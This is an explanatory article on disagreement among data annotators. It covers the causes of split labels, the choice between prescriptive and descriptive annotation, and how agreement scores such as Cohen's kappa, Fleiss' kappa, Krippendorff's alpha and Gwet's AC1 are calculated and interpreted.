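# Agreement and Disagreement Among Annotators: When to Aim for Consistent Labels and When to Keep the Differences

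## What annotators do and why their labels differ

Data annotation means attaching labels to text, images, recordings or other raw material so that a computer system can use it. Annotators mark the pedestrians in street photographs, sort product reviews into favourable and unfavourable, or pick the better of two chatbot answers. Most modern AI systems depend on such labels. When several people label the same thing, their answers often differ, and whoever runs the project has to decide what the difference means. Sometimes it means that something has gone wrong, which was the usual assumption for decades. At other times the annotators have understood the task but see the matter differently, and a project that "corrects" their labels discards information it paid to collect.

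### Items, annotators, guidelines and gold labels

An *item* is one thing that needs a label, such as a forum post, a photograph, or a pair of model answers. An *annotator* is whoever assigns the label, which may be a specialist, a student, a crowdworker who takes small paid tasks online, or a language model that stands in for a person. Annotators work from *annotation guidelines*, the written instructions that list the possible labels and explain how to choose among them.

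Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, divide annotation into labelling in the narrow sense (naming the species of a plant in a photograph), evaluation (scoring an essay, or choosing the better of two AI-generated answers) and production (writing a caption for a video). Agreement has a clear meaning when annotators choose from the same fixed options, but it means much less when each writes a caption. Harvey and colleagues add that it may not mean much for preferences either.

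A *gold label* is the single label that a project treats as correct for an item. It may come from an expert or from a majority vote of ordinary annotators, though some researchers call the majority vote a "silver label". The *ground truth* is the real value that the label is supposed to capture. It may be unknown or disputed, and for some items it may not exist. Harvey and colleagues point out that if the ground truth were available for every item, nobody would need annotators.

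Developers use labels to train models and to evaluate them. In training, a developer shows a model many labelled items and adjusts it until its outputs come close to the labels. In evaluation, the developer counts how often the model's answers match the gold labels on items held back from training. Bad labels can therefore teach a model wrong answers during training and lower a better model's score during evaluation when it answers correctly.

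### Ten annotators and one post

Suppose a company wants a model to flag hateful posts on its forums. Its guidelines define a hateful post as one that attacks people because of the group they belong to. Ten annotators read the post "Send the whole lot of them home." Seven label it hateful and three do not.

If the company keeps only the majority vote, the gold label is "hateful" and the three dissenters vanish from the dataset. In training, this post then counts exactly as much as one on which all ten agreed. In evaluation, a model that answers "not hateful" loses a point for an answer that three people in ten also gave. Whether that is fair depends on why the three voted as they did, and there are at least six possibilities:

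- The three meant to choose "hateful" and clicked the wrong button.
- The guidelines leave open whether a call to expel people counts as an attack on them, and the three took it that it does not.
- The annotators saw the post without the thread around it, and the three supposed that "them" meant a visiting football team.
- The writer either had an ethnic group in mind or did not, but even the full thread leaves this uncertain, and the three guessed differently from the seven.
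- All ten understood the post in the same way, and the three regard a demand for deportation as harsh politics and no more than that.
- The three have no settled view of such posts and might have voted the other way an hour later.

The count is seven to three every time, but the sensible response depends on why the three disagreed. A wrong click needs correcting, a gap in the guidelines needs a clearer rule, and a missing thread needs to be put back on the screen. If nobody can know what the writer meant, the label should record that uncertainty. Where values differ, retraining won't reveal a correct answer, though the company may still pick a rule and ask everyone to apply it. If an annotator had no settled view, there is little in the label to preserve. Real cases are messier because each of the three may have had a different reason.

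Researchers have drawn up several lists of reasons why labels differ, and the lists themselves differ slightly. Harvey and colleagues distinguish error (the annotator did not follow the instructions), ambiguity (the instructions do not settle the answer), impossibility (the item does not contain enough information) and subjectivity (the answer depends on the annotator's values or beliefs). They add identity, for cases where the wrong sort of annotator did the work, such as a language model supplying what were meant to be human preferences. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), which deals with toxic comments online, also allows for "true" randomness. That category comes closest to describing the annotator with no settled view. Such annotators are not unusual. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a finding that annotators answered inconsistently about 25% of the time across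 four language tasks.

Sandri, Leonardelli and colleagues (2023), in *Why Don't You Do It Right?*, tried to measure how common each cause is when annotators label offensive language. They took 2,574 tweets on which five crowdworkers had split four to one or three to two, and had a linguist assign the most likely reason to each. The linguist attributed 1,699 of the disagreements to subjectivity, 503 to ambiguity in the tweet itself, 360 to missing information and 12 to sloppy work.

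The linguist inferred these reasons without asking the crowdworkers, and often attributed a split to personal bias because the topic was divisive. About 40% of the tweets received more than one reason. When a second linguist did the same for 200 tweets, the two agreed only moderately on the reasons. Sloppy work was rare in large part because the makers of the original dataset had already screened out careless workers, so a project with looser controls should expect more slips. Still, the result makes it hard to defend carelessness as the default explanation for disagreement on this sort of material.

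Many managers assume by default that disagreement means annotators have made mistakes. Harvey and colleagues describe 2025 research in which annotation managers treated every low-agreement label as an error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If the instructions were unclear or the items unanswerable, new annotators would have disagreed in the same way.

### How high agreement became the usual test

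The habit of judging labels by agreement comes from content analysis, the branch of social science that classifies and counts what newspapers, films and broadcasts contain. Franzosi, in *Content Analysis*, cites a 1932 article on motion pictures in which a researcher named Dale asked whether trained workers using his categories would get uniform results. A decade later the political scientist Harold Lasswell, who directed a wartime research group on communications, objected that "impressionistic" analysts left room for "whim and caprice" because they did not check their judgements against those of other trained people.

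Lasswell's circle recommended intensive training, detailed rules and, wherever possible, avoiding hidden meanings. In his 1952 textbook, Bernard Berelson made that last restriction part of the field itself, defining it as the description of the "manifest content" of communication. This made it reasonable to demand agreement, since two people ought to be able to agree on whether a film shows a murder. Judging whether a forum post is hateful is much closer to interpreting the hidden meanings that the early analysts were trying to avoid.

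Later content analysts also coded subjective meanings, and they still tested whether coders agreed. Lombard, Snyder-Duch and Bracken (2002), in *Content Analysis in Mass Communication*, cite the argument that agreement matters more when coding is subjective, because readers of the research are likely to share an interpretation that coders share. Agreement also had a practical benefit, since a researcher can divide the material among coders who agree closely enough without it mattering much who labels what.

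Computational linguistics, the study of language by computer, adopted the test in the 1990s. Earlier researchers in the field had shown examples with their own interpretation and left readers to judge whether it was plausible. In *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (1996), Carletta argued that research cannot be replicated if different people cannot agree on the judgements behind it. She urged her colleagues to adopt kappa, a score from content analysis that corrects for the agreement people would reach by chance. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, reports that kappa quickly became the field's de facto standard.

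Artstein and Poesio defend the practice on the grounds that annotators who work separately and keep producing similar labels have probably understood the guidelines in a similar way, and can be expected to go on doing so. They also warn that agreement cannot show the labels to be right, because two witnesses to an event may share the same prejudice. Ten annotators from one political camp might all give the forum post the same label and all miss the same thing.

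Their explanation of low agreement is less convincing. They write that if annotators are inconsistent, either some annotators are wrong or the annotation scheme does not suit the data. That is about right for witnesses to a car accident, because only one thing happened. It also explains disagreements caused by a wrong click or a gap in the guidelines. It does not easily explain why ten people who understood both the rule and the post still chose different labels.

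### The case against a single right label

In *Truth Is a Lie*, an early and much-cited attack on this reasoning, Aroyo and Welty (2015) described seven beliefs behind ordinary annotation practice as myths: that each item has one correct interpretation, that disagreement is bad, that more detailed guidelines help, that one annotator per item is enough, that experts label better, that all items count equally, and that labels stay valid forever.

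Their evidence came from medical text. Annotators read a sentence with two highlighted terms and chose the relation it expressed between them. One sentence called antibiotics the first-line treatment for typhus, and everybody chose "treats". Another said that, with antibiotics in short supply during the Second World War, people used DDT against the insects that spread typhus. Some annotators chose "treats" for this sentence and others chose "prevents". The sentence suggests a connection between antibiotics and typhus without stating one, so the split reflects that vagueness fairly well and doesn't mean that any annotator made a mistake.

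Aroyo and Welty turned the observation into a clarity score. For each possible label, they divide its number of votes by the square root of the sum of the squared vote counts, and the highest result is the item's clarity. A unanimous item scores 1. The forum post would score 7/√(7² + 3²), or about 0.92. With only two options, scores stay high, and even a five-to-five split gets 0.71. They then gave unclear sentences less weight in both training and evaluation, reasoning that a machine should be penalized less for failing where people find the answer hard to settle.

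They also claimed that truth is entirely relative outside mathematics, which goes well beyond their evidence. The same article gives accuracy figures of 81% for the crowd and 79% for medical experts, which make sense only if some labels are right and others wrong. And they did not accept every dissenting vote, since they counted workers as low quality if they consistently disagreed with the crowd and did not generally agree with any other worker. Their examples do support the more modest and more useful claim that a split vote can reflect something about the item, which a project will miss if it treats split votes only as annotator failures.

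Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, introduced the term *human label variation* for plausible variation in annotation that remains when people have given their best judgement. Plank accepts that a single gold label makes sense for questions on which people largely agree, such as "Does this image contain a bird?", but denies that it generally does for "Is this comment toxic?" or for deciding whether "I'm just mad at my agent" is a yes or a no to the question of whether everything is OK.

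Plank prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all hold, and often they can. One of Aroyo and Welty's sentences linked a group of drugs to a disease, and annotators split between "cause" and "side effect". These labels hardly conflict, because a side effect is something a drug causes. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about the reasoning behind toxic comments, provides similar evidence. Its annotators had chosen exactly the same answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question, and then reviewed the places where their labels differed. Once the researchers corrected errors and counted as agreement any differing answers that the annotators accepted as equally correct, the figure was at least 72% on every question. "Variation" also covers real disagreement, as when two people differ over whether a demand for deportation is hateful.

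Plank distinguishes human label variation from *annotation errors*, which are differences caused by such things as attention slips. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) separates the two by the reason behind a label. Labels that differ for valid reasons are human label variation, while a label is an error if the annotator gave it for an invalid reason, such as misunderstanding the instructions or picking the wrong option by accident.

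Under this definition, the number of votes for a label doesn't determine whether it is an error. One of the seven annotators who called the post hateful may have clicked by accident, which would make that label an error even though it matches the majority, while a lone dissenter may have an excellent reason. A project can therefore look for errors and still keep variation, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues insist. Some cases are harder to classify. An annotator who misreads a clear rule has made an error, but one who reads an unclear rule in a way its wording allows has a valid reason, and the problem is in the guidelines. An annotator with no settled view fits neither category well. Plank counted distinguishing errors from genuine variation among the open problems, and doing so takes more evidence than a list of votes.

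These arguments have changed research more than routine practice. In late 2025, Harvey and colleagues interviewed a small group of researchers in North America who managed annotation, and most still aimed for high agreement. Several admitted that it does not guarantee correct labels, but they felt they needed it before outsiders would take their data seriously. In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers published between 2020 and 2025 and were more critical. They argue that the field still treats disagreement as noise, and that pay makes the problem worse. Crowdworkers report that they can lose their payment if they depart from a client's instructions, so they learn to give the answer they think the client wants. Where that happens, annotators may agree unanimously mainly out of caution.

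The company with its seven-to-three vote therefore has two questions to answer. The first is whether the labels should agree. The company must decide this, preferably before it hires anyone, based on whether it wants annotators to apply one stated rule (prescriptive annotation) or give their own judgement (descriptive annotation). If the labels differ, the second question is why, and the company can answer that only by investigating.

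## Deciding whether the labels should agree

Before the forum company hires its ten annotators, it has to decide what the labels are for. It may want to know something about the posts, such as how many name an ethnic group. It may have a policy on hateful posts and need people to apply it. Or it may have no policy yet and want to learn what its users find hateful. A seven-to-three vote on a post is a problem in the first two cases but a valid result in the third.

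### Facts, rules and opinions

When a project sets out to *find a fact*, the correct answer exists before annotation begins. A contract contains a certain number of dates, and a shadow on a scan either is a tumour or isn't. If two annotators give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. Agreement is worth pursuing because it suggests that the labels are correct, though it is weaker evidence than a direct test such as a biopsy.

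Annotators can *apply a stated rule* only after somebody has written it. Whether "Send the whole lot of them home" breaks the forum's policy depends on the policy as well as the post, and the company could have written a different policy. Once it has chosen one, two annotators who apply it correctly should reach the same label. The company mainly wants consistency here, since users will reasonably object if a moderator removes their post and leaves an identical one up.

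When the purpose is to *survey opinions*, each label records something about the annotator. If Maria finds a joke funny and Tom doesn't, both labels can be right, and a manager who persuades Tom to change his label spoils the data. Such a project has no target level of agreement, because the level of agreement, whether high or low, is one of its findings.

A manager who is unsure of a project's purpose can imagine two annotators who paid attention, saw everything they needed and understood the instructions, yet chose different labels. If one of the labels should change, the project's purpose is to find a fact or apply a rule, but if both should stand, the project is a survey.

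The terms *prescriptive* and *descriptive annotation* come from *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021). (NLP, or natural language processing, is the computer processing of human language.) A prescriptive project sets out one belief about the right labels in its guidelines for every annotator to apply, while a descriptive dataset is a detailed survey of what its annotators believe. Linguists use the words in the same way when they say that prescriptive grammar lays down how people should speak and descriptive grammar records how they do.

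This scheme has no separate category for questions of fact. In practice, a fact-finding project looks much like a prescriptive one because its managers also treat disagreement as something to act on, but they have fewer ways to resolve it. A company can settle a disagreement over its own policy by deciding what the policy means, but a hospital can't settle whether a shadow on a scan is a tumour that way.

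The *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), written for work on Chinese court decisions, are a good example of strict prescriptive annotation. At least two annotators label each text without seeing each other's results, and they may not make up their own rules. They then discuss routine differences and record their reasons. If they differ over a core concept, they consult the project lead or an expert for *adjudication*, a ruling that settles the label. Discussion and adjudication make sense when everyone is applying one scheme, but in a survey of how lawyers read the same decisions, they would remove the differences the survey was meant to record.

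Students often learn only the habits that suit prescriptive work. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes courses in which students label material, calculate an agreement score, and then discuss their differences until they agree, even when the task is subjective.

### Why the topic doesn't settle the matter

Whether labels should agree depends on their purpose rather than the topic. Röttger and colleagues illustrate this with hate speech. A researcher may want to model different beliefs about what is hateful, while an engineer at a social media company needs a model that applies the company's content policy. Both could show the same posts to the same people and change only the instructions. Even with medical images, where agreement may seem the obvious goal, someone studying how radiologists differ would want each radiologist's own reading of a scan and shouldn't let them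 confer.

Two projects that both apply a rule may also need different rules. Khurana, Vermeulen and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, point out that a platform may want a broad definition of hate speech because it has to keep its users safe, while a system that supports law enforcement needs a narrow one because the authorities should act only on clear offences. They list five matters for a definition to settle:

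- which groups count as targets
- whether a socially dominant group can be a target
- whether it matters who is speaking
- what kind of negative reference to the group the text must contain
- what effects the text might have

The answers vary even between neighbouring countries. For example, language would be a basis for a protected group in a system built around Belgian law, but not in one built around Dutch law.

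Small differences in wording can also change the label. According to Khurana and colleagues, "They should lock you up!" is a threat but not hate speech, because nothing in it refers to the victim's group. Adding a slur for that group would make it hate speech. "Send the whole lot of them home" is a borderline case, and the forum company has to decide whether "them" is a clear enough reference to a group.

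Surveys also need careful instructions. Khurana and colleagues argue that anyone collecting several viewpoints should specify which aspect of the subject they want viewpoints on. If the company wants to learn which groups its users see as possible targets, it should deliberately leave the list of groups open and fix the rest of the definition. Otherwise annotators will differ over several things at once, and nobody will be able to tell which difference caused a given disagreement.

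Many projects never decide whether their labels should agree. Röttger and colleagues reviewed 11 English-language datasets of hate speech and other abuse. They judged four to be mainly descriptive and five mainly prescriptive, and could not clearly place the other two. One of those two had 11 detailed criteria, but several invited a personal opinion, such as whether a post used a "problematic" hashtag. Labels collected this way don't follow a single rule, and the criteria steer annotators too much for the labels to represent their own views. Khurana and colleagues describe a similar mismatch. Most of the datasets they examined are for training models that give yes-or-no answers, which requires consistent labels, but many of the definitions are loose enough to let in unintended personal judgement.

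A project can't fix this afterwards just by keeping every annotator's vote. Xu and Jurgens concede that researchers who study disagreement often treat it as something they find in a dataset, and seldom as a result of the annotation's design. The disagreement they find may therefore mix real differences of perspective with confusion and fatigue.

### How much annotators bring to the task

The topic does matter in one respect, because it affects how much annotators must rely on their own beliefs. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) adopts a three-part scale that Potter and Levine-Donnerstein proposed for content analysis in 1999.

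*Manifest content* is visible on the surface, such as the number of times the name "Susan" occurs in a document. If two annotators get different counts, at least one of them has miscounted.

Identifying *latent pattern content* takes some inference, but the evidence is in the material. *The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (2021), a study of people who label hate speech, explains that a judge recognizes such content from a meaningful pattern of recurring cues. Kraus and Kroll give the example of sorting images, where some pictures are ambiguous even when the guidelines describe the categories well.

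*Latent projective content* depends on what annotators bring to the text, such as their beliefs and experiences. Kraus and Kroll's example is identifying sexist or political language.

Kraus and Kroll also give an example of how agreement can vary between items in a single task, in which annotators must separate factual statements about religion from evaluative ones. They expect nearly everyone to call "Easter is a Christian holiday" factual, and to call a claim that the most peaceful religions come from India evaluative. They expect annotators to split over a remark about the misery in some men's eyes that ends "Bless them!", depending on where the annotators live and who they are. These predictions are plausible, but Kraus and Kroll offer no vote counts for the three sentences.

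They advise eliminating disagreement about manifest content and preserving it, apart from slips, for both kinds of latent content. This goes too far. Annotators may disagree about whether a blurred photograph shows a dog or a fox, but one answer is correct, and their disagreement reflects uncertainty about a fact. Moderators who apply a policy on sexist language are judging projective content, but their company still needs consistent decisions. The scale is more useful for predicting how hard agreement will be to reach than for deciding whether to aim for it.

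Kraus and Kroll also worry about pursuing agreement on projective content because, they argue, no guidelines can define such content exhaustively without losing *ecological validity*, the extent to which a study's results hold in the outside world. They take an example from Potter and Levine-Donnerstein, in which researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) sorted television programmes by their violence in the 1990s. By this account, the researchers concentrated on high agreement and achieved it, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a show of comic amateur clips, in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would do.

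The Los Angeles Times' *TV Networks’ Handling of Violence Praised by Study* (1995) reports that both shows were among the 10 prime-time series, out of 121, that researchers said raised frequent concerns about violence. The researchers faulted *Walker* for long, graphic fights, and the home videos for painful falls with funny sound effects and no context. An ABC executive objected that most Americans could understand that these were pratfalls.

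The UCLA Center for Communication Policy (1997) deliberately defined violence very broadly, to include slapstick, cartoons and accidents. Student monitors filled in a sheet for every violent scene, and the group met weekly to watch scenes and discuss whether the violence was appropriate in context. Nobody could declare a programme a problem without a ruling from the director. The verdicts may therefore have been consistent as much because one person had the final say as because the students agreed. Placing two shows under "raises frequent concerns" also doesn't mean they were judged equally violent.

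Even so, the case shows that people can apply a scheme consistently and still produce categories that their audience doesn't recognize. That does little harm if the purpose is to apply the Center's criteria, but it matters a good deal if the purpose is to tell parents what they would think of a programme. The Center did compare its methods to those of a parent previewing television for a child.

### What detailed guidelines can do

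Röttger and colleagues tested how much written rules can increase agreement on a contested subject, hate speech. They divided 60 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom into three groups of 20, each with ten men and ten women. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not, in the same order. The groups differed only in their instructions.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
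|---|---|---|---|
| Own judgement | Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful, and ignore what others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, using full guidelines, and ignore your personal feelings | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | Say whether the post meets the criteria for hate speech, meaning that it is abusive and targets a protected group or its members for belonging to it | 72.5% | 0.15 |

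Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, is 1 when they agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by chance. The plain percentages make the own-judgement group look more united than it was. The group's kappa implies that chance alone would have produced about 67% agreement, only slightly less than the 73.9% observed.

Detailed guidelines greatly increased agreement. A short definition had no detectable effect, and the posts that divided the group given one did not differ systematically from those that divided the own-judgement group. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their own views. The forum company's definition of a hateful post is very close to the short one from the experiment, so a manager who gives annotators only that definition is likely to collect their personal opinions, even if the aim is consistent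 labels.

The researchers wanted disagreement, so they picked only posts on which three earlier annotators had split two to one. Kappa for the own-judgement and short-definition groups would probably be higher on an ordinary sample that included obvious cases. The detailed-guidelines group's 0.78 is more impressive because the posts were difficult. However, the prompt for that group also included a request to set personal feelings aside, and the prompt for the short-definition group did not. This request may have helped, but it is unlikely to account for most of the gap between 0.15 and 0.78.

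This result doesn't show that the guidelines were right, because the researchers compared the annotators' labels with one another and not with an independent standard of what is hateful. A rule that counted every post with a question mark as hateful might well have produced an even higher kappa. The result also doesn't show that anyone changed their mind, since annotators can apply a rule they privately think is absurd. In a prescriptive project, kappa measures how consistently people apply the rule, and the rule itself has to be justified separately.

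### One behaviour or many views

The main argument for a single rule is that a product has to make a decision. A moderation system, for example, either removes a post or leaves it up. Röttger and colleagues note that a company may need one specific behaviour even where others would be equally valid. A rule also gives managers a way to check the work, because any disagreement points to something they can fix.

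The objection is that every rule encodes somebody's view. Suppose the company's lawyers decide that "Send the whole lot of them home" is acceptable political speech. Twenty annotators can then apply that decision with perfect consistency, but any objection from the people the post is about will have been overruled before labelling begins. Röttger and colleagues accept that the choice of a belief to encode can disregard minority views, particularly if marginalized people have no part in it. They answer that a written rule is at least visible, so others can examine and challenge it. This is a good answer when the company publishes its guidelines, but not all companies do. Röttger and colleagues themselves mention Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators, which a whistleblower shared in 2021.

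Developers train chatbots on *preference data*, which records which model answers people like better. In *Position*, published in conference proceedings in 2026, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that developers should preserve the label variation in this data as a *Selbstzweck*, an end in itself, and not just use it as a signal to improve a model's performance, because the variation embodies the diversity of human values.

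Xu and colleagues give two examples in which a pair of annotators preferred different answers. In the first, a user asked whether an AI model would need a body to be sentient. One answer said no outright, and the other called the question open. In the second, a user asked for recipes for five blue cocktails. One answer went straight to the first recipe, while the other began with chatty remarks. Neither case seems to contain an error for a manager to correct. Xu and colleagues also cite research on two preference datasets in which more than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure annotation error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. They report that the major public preference datasets nevertheless contain either one annotator's choice or a single merged label for each example.

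This general approach is known as *perspectivism*. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) explains that perspectivists argue for methods that keep annotators' differing opinions, and not only in the most subjective tasks.

A survey can't specify how a model should act. Suppose the company asks its users about the forum post and 70% find it hateful. The post would come down under a policy of removing whatever a majority finds hateful, but stay up if the policy required 80%. The company might also give more weight to the views of the people the post attacks. The survey results don't determine which policy to adopt, so the company still has to write a rule. Chatbots have more freedom than moderation systems because they can present several views or answer different people differently, but a developer still has to decide when they should.

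Xu and colleagues accept that some settings require one decision. Their model is a court, which issues a single binding ruling by majority vote and formally records the dissenting opinions. They suggest that AI systems could similarly document the competing views behind a decision. They also admit that preserving variation costs more and that distinguishing it from error remains difficult. That difficulty is a problem for anyone who values variation for its own sake, because they may end up preserving errors too.

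"An end in itself" also seems to be a stronger claim than they need. Their best reason for keeping the differences is that chatbots serve people with different values, and a merged label misrepresents those people. That is a strong reason for anyone who wants to represent users' preferences, but it is no reason to keep two different counts of the name "Susan".

The forum company can use both approaches at different stages. It could survey its users, take the results into account when it writes a policy, and then ask annotators to apply that policy consistently. But it would need two sets of labels, each with its own instructions. If it used one set for both jobs to save money, it would end up with the kind of muddled dataset that Röttger and colleagues warn about.

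### Four tasks

Counting the names in a text is about as factual as annotation gets, but it still needs rules on whether a nickname counts and whether "the Smiths" is one name or several. Once those rules are set, careful annotators should agree almost completely.

Marking tumours on a scan is also a question of fact, but the scan may not contain enough information to answer it. The project should aim for agreement among specialists without forcing it, because a doctor who uses the labels needs to know where the specialists were unsure.

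Labeling posts to enforce a content policy requires long guidelines and annotators with the training and time to use them. The annotators' own opinions of the posts are irrelevant to the labels, though they may be worth collecting separately.

The best annotators for humour are members of the audience whose taste matters to the project, and the instructions should explain the rating scale but not what counts as funny. These choices depend on the project's purpose. If a streaming service wanted to label which jokes are puns, its annotators would be applying a definition, and it should expect them to agree.

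| Task | Purpose | Agreement to aim for | Annotators | Guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting names in a text | Find a fact | Almost complete | Any careful reader | Short, with a definition of a name |
| Marking tumours | Find a fact | High, with room to record doubt | Medical specialists | What to mark and how to express uncertainty |
| Enforcing a content policy | Apply a stated rule | High | People with training in the policy | Detailed, with examples and borderline cases |
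| Rating humour | Survey opinions | No target | Members of the intended audience | A plain question and a clear scale |

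## Measuring agreement and reading the score

The simplest measure of agreement is how often annotators give the same label. Two annotators who chose labels without reading the posts would also agree on some of them, so many researchers report a score that allows for chance. This score is easy to calculate but hard to interpret, and specialists have argued for decades about how to read it.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

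*Percentage agreement* is the percentage of items on which two annotators gave the same label, out of all the items they both labelled. If they match on 80 posts out of 100, it is 80%.

Artstein and Poesio give two reasons why percent agreement is a poor basis for comparing projects. First, the agreement expected by chance depends on the number of labels. Two people who pick at random between two labels will agree half the time, but with three labels they will agree only a third of the time. Second, chance agreement depends on how common each label is. Suppose 95% of the items in a project belong under one of two labels, and two annotators assign labels at random in that proportion. They will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 of the items, or 90.5%, so a project that reports 90% agreement on such items has done slightly worse than chance.

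Jacob Cohen proposed *Cohen's kappa* in 1960 to correct for chance when there are two annotators:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator of kappa is the agreement that the annotators reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. To get the agreement expected by chance, we multiply the share of items to which the first annotator gave a label by the share to which the second did, then add up these products for all the labels. Kappa is 1 when the annotators agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as chance predicts, and negative when they agree less often than that.

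*Fleiss' kappa* uses the same formula for any number of annotators, but measures agreement by counting the pairs of annotators who agree. The ten annotators who split seven to three over "Send the whole lot of them home" form 45 pairs. The seven make 21 agreeing pairs and the three make 3, so agreement on the post is 24/45, or 0.53. In general, if c annotators label an item and n of them choose a given label, the item's agreement is the sum of n(n − 1) over all the labels, divided by c(c − 1). Observed agreement is the average over all items. Each label makes up a share of all the labels given across the dataset, and expected agreement is the sum of the squares of those shares.

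Pooling makes a small difference even with two annotators. Suppose both label 40 posts "hateful" and another 40 "not hateful", and for the remaining 20 the first annotator says "hateful" and the second says "not hateful". Cohen's expected agreement is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, which gives a kappa of 0.62. Fleiss' version pools the labels, which raises expected agreement to 0.50 and lowers kappa to 0.60. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, object that Cohen's kappa rewards annotators for this sort of one-sided disagreement.

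Artstein and Poesio partly defend calculating chance agreement from each annotator's own label distribution. If an optimistic stock analyst and a pessimistic one both recommend a share, their agreement is more convincing than the same advice from two optimists. But Artstein and Poesio prefer pooled distributions for judging whether other annotators would produce the same labels, which is what most projects want to know. They also found that the gap between the two scores shrinks as annotators are added. In a study with 18 annotators, the scores never differed before the third decimal place.

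### Missing labels and ordered scales

Both kappas have two practical limits. They count every disagreement as equally serious, and in their standard form they need a full set of labels. *Krippendorff's alpha* avoids both problems by measuring disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Each pair of labels has a distance, which is 0 if the labels are identical. Observed disagreement is the average distance between labels that different annotators gave to the same item. Expected disagreement is the average distance between any two labels in the dataset, whichever items they came from. Alpha uses whatever pairs exist, so annotators can skip items, but an item with only one label contributes nothing.

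The distances depend on the scale. For unordered labels such as "dog", "cat" and "fox", every mismatch has a distance of 1, and alpha is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa. For numerical scores, the distance is the square of the difference, so a 4 against a 5 counts as 1 and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. For ordered labels without fixed gaps, such as "mild", "moderate" and "severe", the distance depends on how many of the labels in the data fall between the two.

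An example from Hayes and Krippendorff shows how much the choice of distances between ratings can matter. Five people rated 40 newspaper articles on how they portrayed an election challenger, from "sure loser" (0) to "likely winner" (3). Some raters skipped articles, so there were 159 ratings instead of 200. Treating the ratings as ordered gave an alpha of 0.76, but treating them as unrelated categories gave 0.48, because most disagreements were only one step apart. A manager should choose distances that suit the scale before seeing the scores, since afterward it would be easy to pick whichever looks better.

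According to *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021), alpha is 0 when annotators can't tell the items apart or draw their labels at random from the overall pool. Statistics How To's *Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability Estimate* describes 0 as perfect disagreement, which is wrong because annotators who consistently contradict one another can score below 0.

| Data | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
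| Two annotators, unordered labels | Cohen's kappa, or alpha |
| Many annotators, unordered labels, none missing | Fleiss' kappa, or alpha |
| Some labels missing | Alpha |
| Ordered labels or numerical scores | Alpha with matching distances, or a weighted version of Cohen's kappa for two annotators |

Hayes and Krippendorff recommend Krippendorff's alpha for all kinds of data. Krippendorff developed the measure, so he has an interest in recommending it, but the advice is sensible for a project that needs one measure for several kinds of data.

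### Why 80% agreement can score 0.60 or 0.05

Suppose two annotators label 100 posts from a political forum, where hateful posts are common, and 100 from a gardening forum, where they are rare. The annotators agree on 80 posts from each forum.

| | Political forum | Gardening forum |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "hateful" | 40 | 2 |
| Both say "not hateful" | 40 | 78 |
| Only the first says "hateful" | 10 | 10 |
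| Only the second says "hateful" | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected agreement | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.60 | 0.05 |

On the political forum, each annotator calls 50 posts hateful and 50 not. Expected agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.60. On the gardening forum, each calls 12 posts hateful and 88 not. Expected agreement is 0.12 × 0.12 + 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.7888, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.7888)/(1 − 0.7888), or about 0.05.

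The two annotators agreed on hateful posts only slightly more often than chance would predict. Of the 12 gardening posts that the first annotator called hateful, the second called only 2 hateful. If the second annotator had picked 12 posts at random, the expected overlap would have been 1.44. Nearly all of the 80% agreement comes from posts that both annotators labeled "not hateful", and they would have agreed on most of those just by giving that label to almost everything.

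Feinstein and Cicchetti described this in 1990 as one of two paradoxes of kappa. The other is that kappa can go up when annotators use the labels at different rates, as in the earlier example that scored 0.62.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, treats the low scores as a flaw in the formulas. In Gwet's example, two raters classify 125 people as having a trait or not and agree on 94% of them, yet the pooled kappa is −0.03. Gwet argues that such formulas overestimate chance agreement, because raters agree by accident only when at least one of them is guessing, and they guess on some items but not all.

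Gwet's alternative, AC1, therefore estimates expected agreement differently, as 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of "yes" labels. The reasoning is that guesses would be split evenly between the two labels, so lopsided labels suggest little guessing. For the political forum, the estimate is 0.5 and AC1 is 0.60, the same as kappa. For the gardening forum, the estimate is only 0.21 and AC1 is 0.75. With two labels, Gwet's expected agreement is always 1 minus the pooled kappa's, so the two corrections differ more as one label gets rarer.

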